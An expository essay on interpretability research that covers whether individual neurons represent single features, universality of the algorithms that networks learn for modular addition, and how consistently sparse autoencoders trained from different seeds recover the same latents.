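Curve detectors are an easy case for the idea that a neuron stands for one thing, but Olah and colleagues also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they did not think it was detecting something that cats and cars share.

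A circuit for cars seemed to explain how such neurons arise. One neuron in a middle layer, 4c, detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its outgoing weights spread the car signal over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car neuron. Because the network had a neuron just for cars before it mixed them with dogs, the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell the two apart.

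Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" with this example. They proposed that this let the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer could determine from the pattern of activity which was present. If networks usually store features this way, their features don't correspond one-to-one with their neurons.

### Cammarata's second look

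Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. Superposition requires a later neuron to read the combination of dog neurons and recover the car. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that no neuron does this. He now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalization and knows of no other published circuit with the right form for superposition.

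He also blames InceptionV1's design for the fact that he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its late layers. He trained a version with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. This shows that an image classifier can work with neurons that people can understand, but not that the original network's neurons were understandable all along. To address that, he retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons through training. They had come to respond to more things, but these were related to what they already detected rather than arbitrary.

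Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the first and last have nothing obvious in common. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. A prototype model would fit such a category poorly, because its members are linked in a chain and need not resemble a central example.

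When he trained the improved image model at sizes spanning a factor of 300, the neurons stayed interpretable, but how much each one covered changed. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. So even if every neuron stands for one thing, what those things are depends on the size of the network.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can take large positive or negative values, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 had succeeded for under 2% of them. Better tools, newer models and the definition of a job may all have contributed to the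 difference. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of other voyages. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many of these weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

The cat-and-car neuron shows how much can depend on that choice. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *Zoom In* had ruled out this sort of shared feature. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is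 very different from knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

### Two studies that return to neurons

In November 2026, two groups published more systematic tests of neurons in MLP layers. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One can therefore describe a neuron by the text that activates it or by the vector it adds.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

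For each strong activation, they then traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether a model could predict the neuron's behaviour from the description alone. The model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which worsened the predictions of the network it belonged to, and then filled in activations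 guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, focused on the vector each neuron adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates it didn't mention the name.

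Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

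A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons are therefore useful without further training, but they miss some of what a trained detector can find.

An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation takes no more MLP neurons than SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

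### Why the evidence for superposition still stands

These results conflict with superposition less than they seem to, partly because they come from a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream has to hold far more relative to its size. In GPT-2 medium, for example, 98,304 MLP neurons write to a stream with 1,024 dimensions, so at most 1,024 of the vectors they add can be at right angles to one another. Linsefors also argues that overlapping features in every part of the network would create too much interference.

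The toy network of Elhage and colleagues fits this division. It compressed five features into two numbers without applying a ReLU to those numbers, which makes them more like a residual stream than an MLP layer. A language model could therefore have MLP neurons that each do one job and still hold many overlapping features in its residual stream.

The argument about image classifiers is harder to settle this way because both sides are describing the same neurons. Gorton's curve latents combine several neurons from the layers that Olah and colleagues studied. For AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This is evidence against treating neurons as the natural units of every network,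 though it doesn't prove superposition.

Weak activations are another source of disagreement. The curve neuron that *Curve Detectors* examined most closely was active at about 11% of image positions, usually weakly. Its strongest activations were almost always responses to curves, but across all activations, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its total activity. The rest came from images that Cammarata had labelled as something else, though many of these turned out to contain faint curves. The neuron therefore looks more specific to curves when only its strong activations are counted. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, because the loss rose so little without the others. Still, removing a feature that matters in very few texts raises the average loss only slightly, so the discarded 92.2% could contain many rare features.

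Dravid and colleagues found that neurons without a partner in another model are less selective, which appears to contradict the 90% estimate. For language models, however, they measured selectivity by whether a neuron's output vector lines up with a small number of tokens. The "John" neuron would probably score well on this measure, but a neuron that signals "this is a legal document" to later neurons might score near zero even if it never did anything else. Dravid and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a neuron stands for one thing, and they treat their scores as rough indicators.

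In larger vision models, they found that a smaller share of the unmatched neurons had a single visual feature. Weak activations can't explain this result, because GPT-5.4 saw only the images that activated each neuron most. Cammarata's image models, by contrast, stayed interpretable at every size. The networks had different designs, which Cammarata says can make a large difference, and the standards for "a single feature" may also have differed. Applying both methods to the same network would show which of these matters more.

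### Clear neurons that do not recur

Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, it doesn't show that separate networks learn the same neurons. The 90% describes neurons within one model, whereas in the largest models that Dravid and colleagues compared, only a small percentage of neurons had a counterpart. Both figures can be right if networks divide the same information among their neurons in different ways.

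Suppose that one image in twenty shows a car and one car in ten is a sports car. Network A has a neuron that is on for every car, and network B has one that is on only for sports cars. Both neurons are easy to understand, but the correlation between them is just 0.31, too low for most matching thresholds. Cammarata's observation that larger networks have more specific neurons suggests that such mismatches should be common between networks of different sizes.

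Recursive generalization could produce mismatches between networks of the same size. If a neuron that first responds to "iy" can develop towards responding to "diy", a similar neuron might develop differently in a network trained from another seed. Someone who had watched each neuron develop could make sense of it, much as the order of SUSTAIN's training items helps explain its clusters, but the final neurons would differ. One could test this by training several copies of a network from different seeds and tracking neurons that start out alike.

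A neuron can also recur in separate networks without standing for one thing. If two classifiers both had the cat-and-car neuron, its activations would match whether it detected a V shape or an arbitrary mixture.

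## Networks that learn modular addition

For a small enough arithmetic task, such as modular addition, researchers can list the features a network might learn, read from the weights which ones it uses, and repeat this for many networks trained from different random seeds. It is hard to establish what a neuron in an image classifier represents, because nobody can list in advance the features the classifier ought to learn.

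The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

### Adding angles on a circle

On a clock face, each number a is at an angle of 30° × a, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, the angle for 2.

A network can store an angle as a cosine and a sine. The number 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

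cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, are only 30° away and get 0.87, so a small error could change the result.

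A second circle helps. Suppose that each number is 150° further round than the one before, instead of 30°. Counting from 0 to 12 now takes five turns of the circle instead of one, so this circle has a frequency of 5. The right answer still scores 1, but 1 and 3 are now far away from it:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
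| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 or 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead of the right answer grows from 0.13 to 1. In general, with modulus p and a set of frequencies k, the score of candidate c is

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

These waves are called Fourier features. For a modulus p, frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 56 different frequencies when p is 113. Since 113 is prime, each frequency puts all 113 numbers at different points on the circle.

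### The algorithm that appears during grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

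The network's learned vectors for the 113 numbers contained only six strong frequencies, and the later layers relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them better. For each of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in its activation.

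As in the clock example, a wrong answer that scores high at one of the five frequencies can be ruled out by its low score at another. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually learned the trigonometric algorithm over the next 8,000. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, when weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

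Nanda and colleagues also trained four copies of the network from other random seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### The same family of features, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether this pattern holds when networks learn to combine the elements of other groups. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Modular addition combines the elements of one such group. Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

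A group's elements can be written as matrices so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Mathematicians have worked out the basic ways to do this, which they call irreducible representations. For modular addition, they are mainly 2 × 2 rotation matrices, with one set for each frequency. For rearrangements, the simplest useful one assigns +1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

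In a general version of the trigonometric algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. It then adds up the diagonal entries of each product. The total is highest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the features that the networks used varied from seed to seed. For addition modulo 113, they were as follows:

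| Seed | Frequencies in the transformer | Frequencies in the network without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 1, 4, 8, 11, 13, 16, 17, 22, 25, 32, 34, 44, 50 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 7, 14, 22, 24, 25, 30, 36, 41, 44, 48, 50 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 18, 28, 34, 37, 39, 45, 47, 52, 54, 55 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 3, 11, 22, 27, 29, 30, 34, 43, 53, 55 |

The networks share about as many frequencies as one would expect by chance. If each network drew its frequencies at random from the 56 available, the six pairs of transformers would share 1.3 in total, on average. They share one, frequency 56. The six pairs of networks without attention would share 15.9, and they share 14. The ten pairs formed by Nanda and colleagues' five networks would share 2.8, and they share three.

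The symmetry of the task explains why. Multiplying all the numbers by the same constant, modulo 113, reorders them but keeps every sum correct. The right constant turns any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favor any particular frequency.

Rearrangements lack this symmetry, and which representations the networks learned was not purely random. Of the six useful representations for rearrangements of five objects, two were the most common across 50 seeds, three appeared less often, and the largest never appeared. The networks usually used two representations. One of the two most common has a close relative of the same size that would perform better for the same total weight, but fewer networks learned it, so the networks did not simply learn the best ones.

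Chughtai and colleagues took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They suggested that researchers might still compile a "periodic table" of features for real tasks, even if no single network uses every entry.

### The clock and the pizza

Even for modular addition, a network's frequencies don't determine how it combines its two inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two procedures that start from the same circles. The clock procedure adds the angles, as in the worked example. This requires multiplying cosines and sines, which a transformer's attention layer can do.

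The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. For 9 and 5, the average is at 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2. For 11 and 3, which have the same sum, the average is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre, and doubling this angle also gives 60°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

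This procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The pizza procedure multiplies the clock's score by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is zero for opposite points. Using several frequencies solves this problem too, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

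Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight all inputs equally. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Keeping only its three main circles reduced this network's accuracy to 91.4%, while the ordinary transformer still got every sum right.

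They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with less attention used the pizza procedure and those with more used the clock, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher level of attention. A network's design therefore strongly influenced which procedure it appeared to use.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a test for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Some of these may have been mixtures of several circles, which could fail the test because it required the main directions of variation to match single waves almost perfectly.

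### A template that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures carry out the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to split a sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 9 and 5 modulo 12, one can add their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders after division by 3 are 0 and 2, which add up to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders after division by 4 are 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer must therefore be 2, the only number on both lists.

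Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind, but each frequency creates approximate ones. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart sit only about 3° apart on the circle, so a neuron that responds to one stretch of the circle responds to numbers such as 0, 8, 16 and 24. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the groupings.

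To test this, McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons in networks of one to four layers, then replaced the neurons with those waves. Accuracy generally stayed the same. The first layer needed only a wave in a plus a wave in b, while later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

They also proved that a few random frequencies are enough. By their formula, a modulus of 113 needs four random frequencies for at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other candidate by more than a tenth of its own score. A modulus ten times as large needs six. The number of frequencies in the trained networks showed the same slow growth. This helps explain why networks trained from different seeds can learn different frequencies and still add equally well.

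Cosets may also connect modular addition with rearrangements, although the evidence conflicts with that of Chughtai and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues cite Stander and colleagues (2024), who examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found that the networks used cosets rather than multiplying matrices. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only modular addition.

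This template is so general that a network that adds angles and one that averages points could both fit it, so the template alone doesn't show that the clock and the pizza are the same procedure. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

### Discs, doughnuts and circles

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed clock networks work like pizza networks. They examined the MLP neurons just before the ReLU. Each of these neurons computes approximately

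cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the activations of those neurons lie on a flat disc, and each pair of inputs sits at the sum of its two points on the circle. This is the pizza arrangement. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither case gives the circle of summed angles that the clock procedure would produce at this stage.

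The researchers trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and found that φ and ψ nearly always matched in transformers, with or without ordinary attention. They also analysed the original clock network of Zhong and colleagues. For the frequency they examined, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. A torus appeared only in networks without attention that received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together.

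They then used topology, which classifies shapes by their holes, to follow the representations through deeper networks. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed hollow. Across 100 seeds for each design and depth, representations in the first layer were mostly discs or tori, and those in later layers were closer to a circle of the possible answers.

This is good evidence against a sharp division between clock and pizza in the first layer. But networks that share the disc can still differ elsewhere, and Zhong and colleagues had measured large differences in how the final scores depended on a − b. A disc and a torus are also different shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as one family because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs turns it into the disc. Whether the networks count as having the same representation depends on accepting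 that step.

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer an explanation for why circles form. With 97 possible answers, neural collapse would place the class means at equal distances from one another in 96 dimensions, but they found networks whose output weights lay on a circle in a single plane. They calculated that the equidistant arrangement lowers the loss by at most a fixed amount, while the circle reduces the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows with the number of answers. The circle is therefore better overall when there are enough answers or enough weight decay.

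The proof assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, and it leads to a single frequency, but McCracken and colleagues rarely found networks with only one. The theory therefore explains why networks learn a circle better than it explains why most of them learn several.

### What the task fixes and what chance decides

The task determines the 56 possible frequencies, but the random starting weights appear to determine which of them a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves this for a simplified network. Each neuron starts with a weak mixture of all the frequencies, whose waves begin at random positions. The frequency whose waves are best aligned between the two layers grows fastest, stays ahead throughout training and comes to dominate the neuron. In principle, one could predict a neuron's frequency before training begins.

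A network's design determines how many of the possible frequencies it uses. The transformers above used three to five, and the networks without attention used 10 to 15. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes an even simpler network that uses all of them. Networks of that design can't differ in which frequencies they use, so even strong universality could hold in that respect. McCracken and colleagues found that adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own vectors for the numbers, reduces the set to a handful, but they don't know why.

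Two networks with no frequency in common could give the same answers from uncorrelated scores, because cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all inputs and candidate answers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the scores of networks that learned addition modulo 31 from the same training pairs had an average correlation of only 0.446. The correlation was about the same, 0.427 to 0.467, between networks trained with different learning rules.

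The same is true of the distances that Laakso and Cottrell compared. On the clock face, 9 and 10 are 30° apart at frequency 1 and 150° apart at frequency 5. If two networks add modulo 113 and have no frequency in common, the squared distances between the number vectors in one network would have a correlation close to zero with those in the other. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm even when their distances do not match and their similarity score is low.

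The frequencies are discrete in that one can count them. A circle has to return to its starting point after 113 steps, so its frequency has to be a whole number, although McCracken and colleagues found a few neurons at half-frequencies in very wide networks. But each frequency needs a circle, much like the one some language models use for weekdays, and no single direction can replace it. Even when two networks pick the same frequency, as two of Nanda and colleagues' networks did with 42, their circles may be turned by different amounts, so their directions may match only after a rotation.

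## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

Two networks that learn modular addition can use different frequencies, so a list of one network's features may not fit the other. Training two SAEs on the same network removes this source of disagreement, because both receive the same activations and differ only in their random starting weights. If the network has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents in a different order.

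### Counting shared latents

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on activity. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

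The researchers paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, running it once on the encoder directions (the rows of E) and once on the decoder directions (the columns of D). They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions are almost never that close by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one of two dictionaries at random. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7.

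Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Most pairs of latents were either close matches or nearly unrelated. After they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could identify which passages activated it with 86.5% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. On average, though, latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations.

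The figures of 42% and 30% reflect the particular SAEs as much as the models they were trained on. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised k, and rose when they trained for longer. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on activity shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

### How often a latent reappears in 96 dictionaries

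If a latent in one SAE has no match in a second, comparing the two can't show whether it would be missing from nearly all other SAEs or just that one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs (16,384 latents, k = 64) with different seeds on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Dividing this count by 95 gives the latent's reappearance probability, so a latent with a match in 76 of the other SAEs has a probability of 0.8.

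The average probability was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia-160M, because Paulo and Belrose used a different model and also required the encoder directions to match. One-to-one matching barely changed the GPT-2 results.

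The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents.

To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fire less often, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still made the reconstruction only slightly worse and did modest harm to GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

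SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights served as a null baseline. Very few of their latents were stable, which shows that the agreement in the trained model depends on what the model learned. Automatic explanations of the random model's latents could still score well, so a high score is poor evidence that a latent will reappear when the SAE is retrained.

Dictionary size had a less consistent effect than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

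### One plane, two dictionaries

Two SAEs can share no latents and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose that some activations lie on a circle in a plane, and that each SAE has three latents for it. The decoder directions in SAE A point to 0°, 120° and 240°, and those in SAE B point to 60°, 180° and 300°. The table shows the strengths that an ideal encoder would give the latents for three activations:

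| Activation | A: 0° | A: 120° | A: 240° | B: 60° | B: 180° | B: 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.87, 0.50) | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.58 |
| (0.50, 0.87) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly. B is A rotated by 60 degrees, so if the activations are spread evenly around the circle, the two also have the same average activity and therefore the same loss. The starting weights determine which one training produces. The closest latents in A and B have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though the two dictionaries would match perfectly in a comparison of subspaces.

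Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents arise this way. They found that the directions of unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The strongest directions among one SAE's unstable latents also described a second SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own strongest directions did.

But the shared region is far larger than a plane. By their measure, the unstable latents occupied 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (at least 450), compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the variation in another set of directions on average, so two regions of this size are bound to overlap substantially.

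Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The plane itself still recurred more reliably than chance would predict. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

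### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Changing an SAE's size also changes its list of latents. A small SAE might have one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as a string of characters), while a larger one has separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

In feature absorption, a specific latent represents information that a general latent would otherwise represent, so the general one doesn't fire. For example, an SAE's latent for words starting with "L" may not fire on "lion", because the latent for "lion" is already active and its direction can include the information about the first letter. Using one latent instead of two makes the description sparser, but it gives the "L" latent exceptions that can't be predicted from its explanation. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why SAEs trained with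 different seeds learn different latents, since longer training increases absorption but also increases the overlap between seeds.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any SAE's dictionary could serve as the definitive list of a model's features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

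"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller SAE had missed features by inserting latents from a larger SAE into it, one at a time. Both were trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented, and these could replace similar latents in it. Larger SAEs therefore find new features and also divide up old ones.

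To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE decomposed the latent for "Einstein" into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger SAEs often contained such combined latents. Similarly, a large SAE may learn a latent for each coloured shape instead of separate latents for three colours and three shapes.

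The completeness test is the more convincing of the two. Breaking "Einstein" into parts shows that its direction has a sparse description, but not that GPT-2 builds the direction from those parts. The second SAE has its own size and sparsity, so its entries may be no more fundamental than the latents it describes. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

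### Dividing a continuous range

Splitting has no natural end if the underlying feature is continuous. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle. The SAEs could lower their loss slightly by using more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

A short calculation shows why. With n evenly spaced latents on a circle of radius 1, exact reconstruction takes an average of

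tan(π/n) / (π/n)

units of activity. This comes to 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 16. Each doubling saves less than the one before, but no number of latents is the correct one, and neither is any starting angle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They contrast it with capture, where a small, fixed group of latents spans the space around the whole curve and is active at every point on it. In their experiments, SAEs usually fell between the two, with many redundant, only partly specialised latents. They argue that disagreement between seeds is natural for such features, because several sets of tiles or axes can describe one curve equally well.

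A matching rule can miss this kind of disagreement if the SAEs divide the curve finely. With three latents on the circle, the two dictionaries above had no match at 0.7. If each SAE had eight evenly spaced latents, every latent would be within 22.5 degrees of one in the other SAE, a cosine of at least 0.92. All eight would count as shared, even if each fired on a different arc from its partner.

### Crowded latents and what a match means

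If many matches were accidental in this way, matches should be most common where a dictionary has many latents with similar directions. Lim and colleagues tested how such crowding relates to stability by training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear across seeds, the opposite of what they had expected. Ranking latents by crowding alone put a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for ranking by how often latents fired, which others had proposed as a predictor.

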